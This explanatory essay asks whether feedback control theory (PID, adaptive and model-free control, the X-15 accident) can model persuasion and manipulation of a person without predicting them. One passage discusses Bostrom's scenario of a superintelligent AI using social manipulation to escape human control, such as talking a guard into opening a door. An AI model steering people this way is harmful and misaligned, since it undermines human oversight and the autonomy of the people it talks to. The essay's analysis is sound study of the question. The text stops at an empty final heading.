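# Feedback control as a model of manipulation: steering a person without predicting them

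## What is a feedback loop, and in what sense could persuasion be one?

Feedback control is a way of steering a system by measuring what it does and using the measurement to choose the next action. Engineers use it in thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and oil refineries, often where nobody could accurately describe the system being controlled. Persuasion looks at least superficially similar. A persuader says something, listens to the answer, and uses it to choose the next remark. If the similarity is more than superficial, a persuader could bring a particular person to a particular view without being able to predict that person, much as a thermostat holds a room at 65°F without a weather forecast. The question matters for sales, politics, and the debate over whether a very capable AI could manipulate the people around it.

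### The thermostat

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, starts with the example of a household furnace. It is 50°F outdoors and the thermostat is set to 55. At six in the morning the setting rises to 65. The room is now colder than the setting, so the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than heat escapes through the walls. Once the room is slightly above 65, the thermostat shuts the furnace off. The room then cools to slightly below 65, and the furnace comes on again. From then on the temperature fluctuates around 65.

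Engineers have a name for each part of this arrangement. The plant is the system under control, here the house. (Benjamin Recht traces the word to chemical process engineering in *The Best Things in Life Are Model Free*.) The controller, here the thermostat, chooses the next action from the measurements. The setpoint is the target value, 65°F. The reading is what the thermometer shows, which may differ from the true state of the house, and the error is the gap between the setpoint and the reading. A disturbance is an outside influence that affects the plant and that the controller did not choose, such as wind or an open door.

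Plant gain is how far, and in which direction, the plant moves for a given push. In the textbook's second example, a car is travelling at 65 mph on a level road and one more degree of throttle adds 10 mph, so the gain is 10 mph per degree. Control authority is how far the available actions can move the plant at all. If a furnace cannot produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of winter, no thermostat, however well designed, will keep the room warm that day.

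Now suppose the owner replaces the thermostat with a timer that runs the furnace for twenty minutes every hour, based on what a 50-degree day requires. The timer is an open-loop controller, which means it follows a fixed plan and doesn't use the results. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes this method as "make a plan and execute it". It works while the plan's assumptions hold. On a 20-degree night, the furnace still runs for only twenty minutes every hour, and the house goes cold. The thermostat is a closed-loop controller because each action depends on the measured result of earlier ones. On the same night, the room drops below 65 sooner, the furnace runs longer, and the house stays warm even though nobody predicted the cold.

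Engineers value feedback largely because it works despite this ignorance. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, lists robustness to uncertainty as one of feedback's two key properties. Recht gives the example of an espresso machine that keeps its water at 203°F even though its owner has no equation describing the kitchen.

A drawback of feedback, according to a lecture from Portland State University, is that the controller acts only after something has gone wrong. Pearson's textbook compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the stretch of road directly ahead. Engineers use forecasts when they have them. For example, power station operators know roughly how demand for electricity rises and falls over a day, so they can adjust the boiler in advance. Feedback can work without a forecast, but a forecast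 is still useful, and a persuader who had a good one would presumably use it.

### A conversation as a loop

Salespeople have their own version of this distinction. *Putting Adaptive Selling to Work*, a chapter of a BCcampus sales textbook, describes someone selling landscaping to a customer who may want either privacy or a view. A salesperson who gives a canned presentation never finds out which, and may spend ten minutes praising tall hedges to a person who bought the house for its view. One who asks, listens and adjusts will find out early. The canned presentation is open-loop and the adjusted one is closed-loop.

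| Term | House | Sales conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | the house | the customer |
| Controller | the thermostat | the salesperson |
| Setpoint | 65°F | agreement to buy |
| Reading | the thermometer | the customer's words, tone and hesitations |
| Error | degrees short of 65 | how far the customer still seems to be from agreeing |
| Action | heat from the furnace | the next remark |
| Plant gain | degrees gained per hour of heating | how far, and which way, a given remark moves the customer |
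| Disturbance | wind, an open door | a rival's offer, a sceptical spouse |
| Control authority | the furnace's maximum output | the most that anything the salesperson could say would achieve |

Textbooks usually count the furnace as part of the plant. For persuasion, it is simpler to treat the person alone as the plant and the persuader's stock of possible remarks as the furnace.

FBSwiki defines feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. By that definition every conversation is a feedback loop, so the term doesn't distinguish persuasion from idle gossip. The comparison is informative only in a stricter sense, in which one party has a target, uses the other's replies to estimate the distance from it, and chooses remarks to reduce that distance.

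Even the sales literature does not keep to the stricter sense. Keller Center's *Adaptive Selling*, written for estate agents, defines the practice as changing sales behavior during or across customer interactions, based on perceived information about the situation or about "differences in buyers". This includes an agent who changes approach when a client frowns at the price, but also one who guesses a client's type on meeting them and picks a pitch to suit it, which is a rough individual forecast made before the client has responded. Evidence that adaptive selling works would therefore not, without more detail, be evidence that feedback works.

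Persuasion resembles a feedback loop in its back-and-forth, as a salesperson makes a remark, hears the reply and revises the next remark. It also has disturbances, such as a customer's mood or a competitor's discount, which arrive from outside. A salesperson who listens can respond to their effects without having anticipated them. The setpoint fits less well, because a thermostat is set to a fixed temperature, such as 65 degrees, whereas a persuader often wants as much movement as possible. *Defining Manipulation*, from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, with the aim of maximizing engagement. No level of engagement would make that system switch off the way a furnace does at 65 degrees.

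The analogy can be partly repaired. Some persuasion has a natural stopping point, such as a signature or a vote. Where it doesn't, the setpoint can be complete agreement, but then the error always has the same sign and the persuader always has a reason to push. The persuader needs the replies to show which push works, which is a search problem. Recht shows that control and search are mathematically closer than they look, because a controller that measures the slope of a curve and drives it to zero is doing what a standard search method does to find the curve's lowest or highest point. A persuader seeking maximum agreement could run this kind of loop, but the replies would have to show whether the latest change of approach had increased or reduced agreement. A thermometer has to provide less information, since it only reports the current temperature.

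The action in a feedback loop is harder to match to persuasion than the setpoint is. A furnace has one dial, and turning it up always warms the house. A persuader chooses among an enormous number of possible sentences that have no order from less to more, and a sentence that wins over one listener can offend the next. So the persuader may not know the size of the plant gain (how far a sentence moves the listener) or even its direction.

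Readings also differ in persuasion, although engineers will recognize the problem that a reading can change without a change in what it is supposed to measure. Pearson's textbook describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. A salesperson whose goal is to hear "yes" can make the same mistake by wearing a customer down until they say it just to leave.

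### Persuasion and manipulation

Experimenters generally use "persuasion" to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is narrower and much harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers a person good reasons, and from coercion, which applies so much pressure that nobody could reasonably expect the person to refuse. Philosophers disagree about which of the influences in between count as manipulation.

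Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by being hidden. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager nagging for a new phone, who hides nothing but is still manipulative in the ordinary sense. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a false belief or a misplaced emotion, such as unearned guilt. This definition fits Iago well but also excludes nagging, along with peer pressure. Defining manipulation as a kind of pressure includes nagging but excludes pure misdirection. Several writers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists. A rough definition is enough for the comparison with control. Here, manipulation means influence through trickery or pressure where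 good reasons should have been used instead, though the boundary is not sharp.

Some of this literature uses mechanical language, but that language doesn't support the control comparison. Cohen holds that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as "mechanification", operating a person as one would operate a mechanism. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". These phrases describe how a manipulator regards the target, and a manipulator can regard someone as a machine and still fail to influence them.

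A more substantial connection appears in the encyclopedia's discussion of intent, which describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries variations of a website's content and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase a targeted behavior. The algorithm may well settle on a deceptive notification even though no one chose it. The same is true of any controller that selects its actions purely by their measured effect. If flattery closes the gap faster than an honest answer, the controller will end up using flattery, because the error signal doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Philosophers disagree about whether the result is manipulation when no one intended it. Michael Klenk's account would count it as manipulation, because it ties manipulation to disregard for whether one's influence reveals reasons to the person being influenced.

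Most experiments measure persuasion rather than manipulation. An experimenter asks people how strongly they agree with a statement, exposes them to a message or a conversation, and asks again. Like the error signal, the change in their answers does not show whether the persuader told the truth. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about manipulation, and they could overstate or understate its effect. A persuader who is free to lie has more things to say and perhaps more control authority, but a target who catches the lie may stop listening.

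### The argument and the claims inside it

The case for taking the comparison seriously can be set out in four steps.

1. Nobody can reliably predict how a particular person will respond to a particular remark.
2. Feedback can control systems that are hard to predict.
3. A conversation supplies feedback, because the person replies.
4. So reliable manipulation may not require an individual forecast, that is, a prediction of how this particular person will respond.

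The argument depends mostly on step 2, which holds for the thermostat because a house responds predictably to heating, even though disturbances such as wind, open doors and weather are hard to predict. With people, the response itself is at least partly uncertain, since the same joke can charm or insult. Feedback copes well when the gain, the size of the response to a given input, is somewhat larger or smaller than the designer assumed. The thermostat example doesn't show whether feedback can cope when the direction of the response is unknown. Step 3 is also weaker than it sounds, because a reply is only a measurement of the person's state. And the conclusion is only that one obstacle to reliable manipulation may be absent. Reliable manipulation could still be impossible if the manipulator has too little influence over the person, just as a small furnace can't keep a house warm in a hard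 winter.

The argument is particularly relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a set of "superpowers" that might matter for an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on them, lists social manipulation as one and gives its uses as escaping human control, gaining support, and encouraging the courses of action that the AI wants. If step 4 is right, the AI would need a guard to keep talking, but it would not need to compute in advance the words that would make that guard open a given door. The sceptical objection that people are too unpredictable for any machine to compute those words, however intelligent it is, would therefore not rule out such manipulation.

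The argument can also count against Bostrom's picture. A thermostat controls temperature through feedback without being intelligent. If persuasion also depends mostly on feedback, then great intelligence may add less to it than the word "superpower" suggests, and a superintelligent persuader would face the same limits as everybody else: poor readings of the listener, too little time, and people whom nothing it could say would persuade. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post). The feedback view would make that order less surprising, though it is hardly evidence for it.

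Discussions of this argument tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a persuader doesn't need to predict how a particular person will respond. Evidence that a persuader can influence strangers while knowing nothing about them supports this claim, whatever method the persuader uses.

The thermostat does not support the much stronger claim that a persuader needs no population knowledge, meaning knowledge of how people in general respond. Whoever installed the device knew that furnaces warm houses and wired it accordingly. Human persuaders likewise start with a lifetime's experience of people, and an AI can acquire something similar in training. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, calls persuasion a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for" application of machine learning. Such training uses feedback from many earlier people, which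 gives the system population knowledge to use in a new conversation. If it then delivers a fixed message, it is operating in open loop with respect to the new listener.

The remaining claim is that persuaders succeed because they use feedback. This can be false even when they don't predict how any individual will behave. Imagine a salesperson who closes 30 sales in 100 attempts with a canned pitch, and 31 in 100 when free to respond to objections. Neither approach requires predicting any one customer, but nearly all of the success comes from a pitch that works on people in general. To show that feedback causes success, one would have to compare persuaders who have the same knowledge and the same things to say, but let only some of them use the replies.

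## How does feedback steer a system whose model is wrong?

A thermostat's installer knows which way the furnace will move the temperature and roughly how far, but a persuader may be wrong about both the direction and the size of their effect on a person. Feedback corrects some mistakes about this effect, the plant gain, and makes others worse, and we can tell which with simple arithmetic.

### One planned push or repeated corrections

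This example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the mathematics. A listener's agreement with a proposal is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the persuader wants to raise it to 60. The push is a number that represents how hard the persuader argues in one turn. The plant gain is the number of points of agreement that each unit of push adds. The persuader believes it is 1, but the true gain, g, is 0.5.

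An open-loop persuader pushes once, by 30. Agreement rises to 45 and stays there, which leaves an error of 15.

A closed-loop persuader measures the error every turn and pushes by k times that error. With k = 1, the first push is again 30 and produces a rise of 15. The persuader then measures an error of 15 and pushes by 15, which leaves 7.5, and the next push leaves 3.75. The persuader still believes that the gain is 1, and every push achieves half of what was expected. The error shrinks anyway because each push is based on the error measured after the last one.

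In general, a push of k times the error moves agreement by kg times the error, so each turn multiplies the error by (1 − kg). The error shrinks toward zero if that factor is between −1 and 1, which requires kg to be between 0 and 2. With k = 1, the loop therefore works for any true gain g above 0 and below 2, but it works slowly when g is near 0. If g were 0.01, the persuader would need about 69 turns to halve the error.

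The table gives the error after each turn for several true gains, with k = 1. The calculation doesn't cap agreement at the ends of the scale. A negative error means agreement has passed 60.

| True gain | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 0.5, with a drift back of 3 points a turn | 30 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 2.2 | 30 | −36 | 43.2 | −51.8 | 62.2 |
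| −0.5 | 30 | 45 | 67.5 | 101.3 | 151.9 |

With a gain of 2.2, the listener moves in the right direction but reacts so strongly that each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. Reducing k to 0.5 would fix this by changing the factor to −0.1, so that the error is almost gone in two turns.

### Drift and the PID law

Now suppose the listener slides back by 3 points every turn, perhaps because a friend keeps arguing the other side. The error falls from 30 to 18, 12, 9 and 7.5, then levels off at 6. There, each push of 6 gains 3 points, which the drift cancels. Proportional correction pushes in proportion to the current error, so it can offset a steady drift only if some error remains. Raising k to 1.5 would reduce the remaining error to 4.

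Integral action removes the remaining error. The controller keeps a running total of the errors and adds a push proportional to that total. If the persuader starts keeping the total at the stall and adds a fifth of it to each turn's push, the error goes from 6 to 5.4, 4.6, 3.7 and 2.9, and drops below 1 after eight turns. The total stops growing only when the error reaches zero. By then it supplies a push of 6 a turn, which exactly cancels the drift, even though the rule has no term for the drift.

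The running total can also make agreement overshoot. If the persuader had started adding up errors on the first turn, the large early ones would have inflated the total, and agreement would have reached about 63 before coming back.

Engineers usually combine these corrections in the PID law, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Recht writes it as

u(t) = k_P e(t) + k_I ∫ e(s) ds + k_D de/dt

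where u is the action and e is the error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it can ease off the push as the target approaches. It also amplifies noise in the readings. Recht passes on, as something he has heard in differing versions, that about 95 percent of control systems use PID and that very few of those use the derivative term. If that is roughly right, engineers configure most of the world's control loops by choosing two numbers.

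With integral control, any remaining error keeps changing the action, so if the action has settled at a constant value, the error must be zero. This holds for a plant of any gain, provided that the loop settles. Engineers can prove convergence only for fairly restricted classes of plant, and Recht notes that they generally regard PID as a tool for simple loops that hold something steady. Holding a listener at 60 against a drift would be such a task, but leading someone through a series of changing beliefs would be closer to the robotic acrobatics he gives as a harder case.

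### Why a halved gain may hardly matter

Feedback can tolerate a wrong gain much better than the turn-by-turn example suggests. Take a plant that responds at once, such as an electronic amplifier, and let the loop gain L be the output that the controller and plant together produce for each unit of error. If r is the target and y the output, then y = L(r − y), and rearranging gives

y = r × L/(1 + L)

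Feedback lets engineers get precise behavior from imprecise parts. With a loop gain of L = 99, the output is 99 percent of the target. If an aging component halves the plant gain, L falls to 49.5 and the output to 98 percent of the target, a change of about 1 percent. Without feedback, the same fault would halve the output.

A persuader can't achieve much of this precision. A loop gain of 99 requires almost instant corrections, but in conversation the persuader must finish a remark and wait for the reply, and the example showed that kg must then stay below 2. A persuader who has the gain wrong can still steer the listener by repeating modest corrections, but only if the listener stays for several turns.

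### When the push works backwards

If the true gain is −0.5, the appeal puts the listener off instead of winning them over, and the error grows from 30 to 45. The persuader responds by pushing harder, which raises the error to 67.5, more than the scale allows. Feedback does worse here than the fixed plan, because the open-loop persuader stops after losing 15 points, while the closed-loop persuader keeps repeating the mistake with more force.

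No choice of k solves this, because k must have the same sign as the gain to work. The persuader must therefore know the direction of the effect or learn it.

A persuader might infer the direction of an appeal's effect from how people generally react, but how much this helps depends on whether reactions vary within each listener or between listeners. Suppose an appeal has a gain of 0.5 three times in four and −0.5 otherwise. If each listener's reaction varies at random from turn to turn, the error shrinks on average by a quarter each turn, and a persuader who knows only the general tendency will usually succeed by persisting. If instead a quarter of listeners always react badly, persisting brings the other three quarters to the target of 60 but drives that quarter steadily away. To reach them, the persuader has to notice the reversal and change the approach.

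### Robust control

Engineers have several ways to control a system they don't fully know. In robust control, they keep one fixed controller and prove that it works for every system within a stated distance of the assumed model. In the example, the assumed gain is 1 and the true gain is 1 + δ, where δ is the modeling error. With k = 1, each turn multiplies the listener's error by −δ, so the loop settles whenever δ is between −1 and 1.

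That is the small-gain condition in its simplest form. If a signal always comes back smaller after one trip around the loop, including through the modeling error, it cannot build up. The general theorem applies the same test to plants with memory and to errors that change over time. A loop that fails the test may still be stable.

The condition can give guarantees about a listener who is unpredictable within limits. If the gain changes every turn but stays between 0.2 and 1.8, each turn leaves at most 80 percent of the error, so ten turns reduce an error of 30 to little more than 3 at worst. The persuader doesn't need to predict the next gain. Smaller corrections work for a wider range of gains. With k = 0.5, a constant gain can be anything up to 4, but the listener whose gain is 0.5 now moves more slowly, with errors of 30, 22.5, 16.9 and 12.7.

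All of this depends on the bound. A furnace manufacturer can measure a thousand furnaces and publish the range of their responses. A persuader would need a comparable range for how people respond to a kind of remark, and it would have to contain only positive values, meaning that no listener is unmoved or moved the wrong way. A robust controller can do without a forecast of the individual only because somebody knows the population well enough to rule out such listeners.

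### Adaptive control

An adaptive controller estimates the plant while acting on it, so it needs much less information about it at the start. In the running example, the crudest version would divide the last change in agreement by the last push and use the result as the gain for the next turn. Without drift, this handles a reversed gain very well. The first push of 30 lowers agreement to 15, so the estimated gain becomes −0.5 and the next push is −90, a strong appeal of the opposite kind. That push moves agreement straight to 60.

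With the gain back at 0.5 and the drift of 3 points a turn added, the same rule does well for two turns and then fails. Agreement rises from 30 to 42 and then to 61.5. The error is now small, so the next push is too, at about −3.5. Agreement falls by 4.7 points, of which 3 are drift. Because the rule has no term for drift, it treats the whole fall as an effect of the push, and the estimated gain rises to 1.37. On the next turn, agreement falls by 1.8 after a push of 2.4, so the estimate drops to −0.77. This gives the fifth push the wrong sign, and agreement falls to 48.7.

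A better rule would average over several turns and estimate the drift separately. It would still learn little while controlling well, because a controller learns about the system it controls by disturbing it, which good control avoids. This is why proofs that adaptive estimates converge to the true values require inputs that vary enough. A persuader who has brought someone nearly to agreement and now says only mild things learns little about what a strong remark would do.

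For a long time, the standard proofs also assumed that the designer knew the sign of the gain. In 1983, Roger Nussbaum showed that a controller for a simple linear plant can work without this knowledge. In his method, the controller's own gain swings between positive and negative values, and the swings widen for as long as the error persists. Eventually a swing has the right sign and enough strength, the error dies away, and the swinging stops. So a controller can in principle steer a plant without knowing which way it will respond. However, the method pushes hard in the wrong direction for a while, and the proof assumes that the plant stays in the loop, whereas a listener can walk away.

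### How adaptive controllers failed in simulation

By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable for any plant of an assumed form. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when that form is slightly wrong. The proofs required an upper limit on the plant's complexity and exact knowledge of its relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between the action and the output. No physical system meets these requirements exactly, because each has some fast behavior, such as the flexing of a part, that the designer leaves out of the model.

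The simulated plant was mostly a simple first-order system, which closes the gap to its final value the way a cup of coffee cools to room temperature. It also had a pair of extra dynamics, about fifteen times faster and well damped, which the adaptive controller's design ignored. The controller's target swung about two and a half times a second, the frequency at which the extra dynamics delay the response by half a cycle. A correction delayed by half a cycle reinforces the error. The swings grew and the system went unstable, which did not happen when the target swung at about half that frequency.

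The tests with disturbances are more troubling. Rohrs and colleagues held the target constant and added a modest oscillating disturbance at the slower frequency. The output appeared to settle, with a small steady oscillation left over, but one of the controller's internal gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. With a target of zero and a constant disturbance, the gain also drifted until the loop became unstable, although the disturbance had to be larger to cause this in a similar time. The adjustment rule changes the gains for as long as an error remains, so an error that the controller can't remove keeps pushing them further, and a smaller disturbance only delays the instability.

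Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice. When a journal published the work under the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the editor noted that it had "spurred much discussion" for years and attached a commentary by Karl Åström. Later designs solved part of the problem. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, present a solution that uses a projection algorithm to keep the adapted gains inside preset limits. It covers linear plants whose properties don't change over time and whose internal states the controller can measure, and a person meets none of those conditions.

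The drifting gain has a plausible counterpart in conversation. Suppose a listener's remaining doubt comes from a spouse's objection, which nothing the persuader says can affect. A persuader who treats any remaining doubt as a reason to press harder will keep raising the pressure, while the listener may look settled for a long time. The simulations show that a steady output is poor evidence that an adaptive loop is working, though they cannot show that people then break off suddenly.

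### The X-15

The best-known failure of adaptive control in practice killed a pilot. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that climbed from dense air to heights with almost no air, on some flights into space, so the same movement of its tail surfaces could have a large effect at one moment and almost none a minute later. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive system, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its own gain until the aircraft began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. High gain made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way in all conditions, because L/(1 + L) stays close to 1 when the loop gain L is large.

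This worked well for most of the 65 flights. NASA reported that the designers had not needed accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and that the system compensated for changes to the aircraft itself. They did need to know how fast the aircraft's natural motion was and the lowest frequency at which its structure would vibrate, because the test oscillation had to fall between the two. NASA also reported that the gain sometimes rose too high in flight and produced diverging motions, and that a pilot's commands could lower it at a bad moment.

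On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to about 266,000 feet. The timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, starts one minute after launch, when electrical arcing in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The nose drifted to the right. Adams reported instrument warnings and later a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

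How much the adaptive system was to blame is disputed. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their model reproduced the drift, the spin and the limit cycle, and a modern adaptive controller handled the same fault safely. They inferred that all of the program's flights would have been safe with today's designs. The simulation gives limited support for that inference, because they assumed the size of the fault and did not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

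NASA's later review, which used reconstructed flight data, describes a more complicated accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss of control to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues add that the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They nevertheless hold that oscillations induced by the adaptive system produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the system off would probably have prevented them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The feedback loop therefore destroyed an aircraft that had just come out of a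 spin, in an emergency the loop had not started.

A salesperson who presses until the customer bristles, then eases off slightly, follows something like the MH-96's rule. The salesperson finds the limit without any prior knowledge of that customer, but also keeps the conversation constantly close to it, with little margin for an unrelated disturbance such as a bad phone call.

### Searching for a maximum

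The methods so far need a target value. A persuader who wants as much agreement as possible doesn't have one and must search for the maximum. The control method for this problem is extremum seeking. The controller makes small trial changes to its action, observes whether the output rises or falls, and moves in the direction that improves it.

In another invented example, a persuader can vary bluntness from 0 to 10, and agreement settles at 60 minus the square of the distance between bluntness and 4. The persuader doesn't know this formula and starts at a bluntness of 1, where agreement is 51. Trials at 0.5 and 1.5 give 47.75 and 53.75, so the slope is 6 points per unit. If the persuader measures the slope again at each step and moves by a quarter of it, bluntness goes to 2.5, then 3.25, then about 3.6, and approaches the best value, 4. Engineers usually do this continuously, by adding a small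 regular ripple to the action and checking whether the output ripples in step with it or in the opposite direction.

Extremum seeking is an attractive answer to the sign problem because it discovers the direction of the effect through trials, but its requirements are demanding. The output must settle between trials, and the effect of a small trial must be visible in the readings. The trials must also be comparable, which is difficult with people because hearing the blunt version of an argument changes how someone responds to the gentle version. Even when these requirements are met, the method may find a local maximum rather than the highest one.

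### "Model-free" control

Fliess and Join (2013), in *Model-free control*, go furthest in dispensing with a description of the plant. In place of one, they use an equation that holds only for a moment:

rate of change of output = F + αu

Here u is the action and α is a constant that the engineer picks by trial and error. F is a single number that stands for everything else, including the unknown parts of the plant and all disturbances. The controller constantly re-estimates F from recent data, which Fliess and Join compare to drawing a complicated curve on a screen with short straight segments. It then subtracts the latest F, adds a correction proportional to the error, and divides by α.

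In the running example with drift, the persuader sets α = 1 although the true gain is 0.5, and changes F by the full error each time. Agreement goes from 30 to 42, 57, 66 and 67.5, then comes back and settles at 60. F ends at −6, of which 3 points come from the drift and 3 from the wrong α, because a push of 6 delivers 3 points less than the equation predicts. The method corrects for both without separating them.

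This method is impressive but less new than its name suggests. Fliess, Join and Riachy (2011), in *Rien de plus utile qu’une bonne théorie*, show that when the controller acts in discrete steps, the simplest version of their method is identical to an ordinary proportional-integral controller with particular settings. In the example, F plays the role of the running total of errors. The main advantage they claim is easier tuning. They also compared their method with a conventional PID controller in a simulated heat exchanger. They reduced the flow by 30 percent and the heat conduction by 50 percent, as partly blocked pipes might, and adjusted neither controller. Their method performed as before, while the PID controller got noticeably worse. They ran this comparison themselves, and they tuned the PID controller by a standard recipe for the unblocked pipes. Fliess and Join also list many practical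 applications, some of them patented.

The engineer still needs some knowledge of the system. α must have the right sign, because the example diverges with a true gain of −0.5 and α = 1. The engineer also decides whether the equation describes the output's rate of change or its acceleration. The rate is nearly always enough, which Fliess and Join attribute to friction; when they removed the friction from a simulated oscillator, performance collapsed. Fliess and colleagues also assume that the plant is minimum phase, which excludes, roughly speaking, plants that first move the wrong way before the right way. An argument that annoys people at first but wins them over by the next day would be excluded. Nobody can check this assumption mathematically without equations, so the engineer has to judge it from good experimental knowledge of how the plant behaves, as they note in a footnote.

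### What the designer still has to know

| Method | What can stay unknown | What the designer must still know or arrange |
|---|---|---|
| PID | the exact gain; the size of a steady drift | the direction of the effect; a rough upper limit on the gain |
| Robust control | which plant it is, within the stated bound | an approximate model; a trustworthy bound that rules out a reversed effect |
| Adaptive control | the size of the gain and, with Nussbaum's method, its sign | the general form of the plant; inputs varied enough to learn from; some limit on how far the estimates may drift |
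| Extremum seeking | the direction and size of the effect; the best value | something to vary gradually; a plant that settles between trials; readings that register small changes |
| Model-free control | nearly all of the plant's equations; the disturbances | the sign and rough size of α; whether a first-order equation will do; that the response doesn't begin in the wrong direction |

These methods don't require a forecast of what an individual plant will do next, which gives some support to the weakest of the claims about persuasion, but they do require some knowledge of the kind of plant it is. Furnace installers, the MH-96's designers and the engineers who pick α all got that knowledge from experience with similar equipment, and Fliess and Join acknowledge that industrial control has always relied on people who know the system's behavior well. For a persuader, the equivalent is knowledge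 of how people in a population tend to respond.

Every method here needs an adjustable quantity that runs from less to more. The table omits this requirement because engineers rarely have to think about it. To use one of these methods on a listener, a persuader must first rank the possible remarks, for example by deciding that one sentence is a blunter version of another or that a second statistic is a stronger push than the first. These judgments come before choosing k, and they too depend on knowing how people in general hear such remarks.

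## Does a controller need a model after all?

Engineers who design feedback loops always know something about the system being controlled, if only which way it moves when pushed. Writers on control have disagreed for decades about whether the controller itself must contain any of that knowledge. The question matters for persuasion because a persuader usually has to design the loop as well as act as its controller.

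### The case that a thermostat has no model

Richard Kennaway argued on an online forum in 2009 that a controller can work without a model of what it controls. He used "model" to mean signals inside the controller that relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding things outside. A flight simulator has a model in this sense, because its signals for speed, height and lift change together as those quantities do in a real aircraft. A thermostat has only a reading, a setting and a rule for switching the furnace on and off. Cruise control also works without a model. It opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below its set speed, whether a hill, a headwind or four heavy passengers slowed the car.

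Kennaway had also built a simulated six-legged robot run by 44 controllers, each pushing in proportion to an error. The robot walks over uneven ground toward food and resists a simulated wind, although it cannot sense the wind or the ground ahead. It does contain a small model of itself, because it calculates where its feet are from its joint angles and limb lengths. People who watched it go around a hill tended to assume that it had planned the route.

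People can do something similar in a simple computer task, using a mouse to keep a drifting mark next to a fixed one. The drifting mark's position is the sum of the mouse's position and a slowly changing disturbance that the person never sees separately. When Kennaway tried it, the correlation between his mouse movements and the disturbance was −0.987, where −1 would be a perfect mirror image, so he had almost exactly cancelled an influence he couldn't see. A persuader who did the same would offset a rival's arguments without learning that the rival existed. However, remarks don't affect listeners as quickly or consistently as the mouse moves the mark.

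Kennaway's critics replied that he had defined models too narrowly. One proposed that a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two are correlated, so that knowing the controller's state helps to describe the environment. A thermostat passes this test because its reading tracks the temperature. Kennaway answered that a thermometer on the wall has the same correlation and controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its switching rule, which doesn't represent anything. This seems right, because if a thermometer has a model, then having a model can't explain control.

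Other critics said that the device works because of the designer's model and merely stores the result. Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model but held that it stays with the designer. Once the thermostat is on the wall, it works only by what is inside it, and it follows the same rule whether or not the rule is succeeding. When it is hotter outside than the setting, a heating thermostat leaves the furnace off and the room stays too hot, but nothing in the device registers the failure.

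The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Kennaway was explaining how a thermostat operates, and his critics were explaining why working thermostats exist. If people wired thermostats at random, about half would turn on the furnace when the room was too hot. One critic, who helped teach sailing, gave the example of beginners, who turn the tiller too timidly or too hard until they have seen how the boat responds. Their steering rule may end up as simple as a thermostat's, but they need evidence to arrive at it. A persuader's rules likewise depend on evidence, so Kennaway's argument doesn't remove the need for population knowledge.

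A more technical reply was that a simple rule can be mathematically equivalent to a forecast. If the plant is linear, the disturbances are random and well-behaved, and the aim is to minimize the squared error, then a controller that calculated the probability of every possible future would choose the same actions as a suitable linear rule. An observer who saw only the actions couldn't tell which one chose them. Similarly, a salesperson who always seems to know what to say next may understand the customer deeply or may be following a few good rules.

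Predictions are still useful when available. A fielder can catch a ball by running to keep it at a constant angle, without working out where it will land. But a fielder who sees early that the ball is out of reach and stops running has made a prediction. A persuader who can't make that kind of prediction will spend many turns on people who were never going to agree.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

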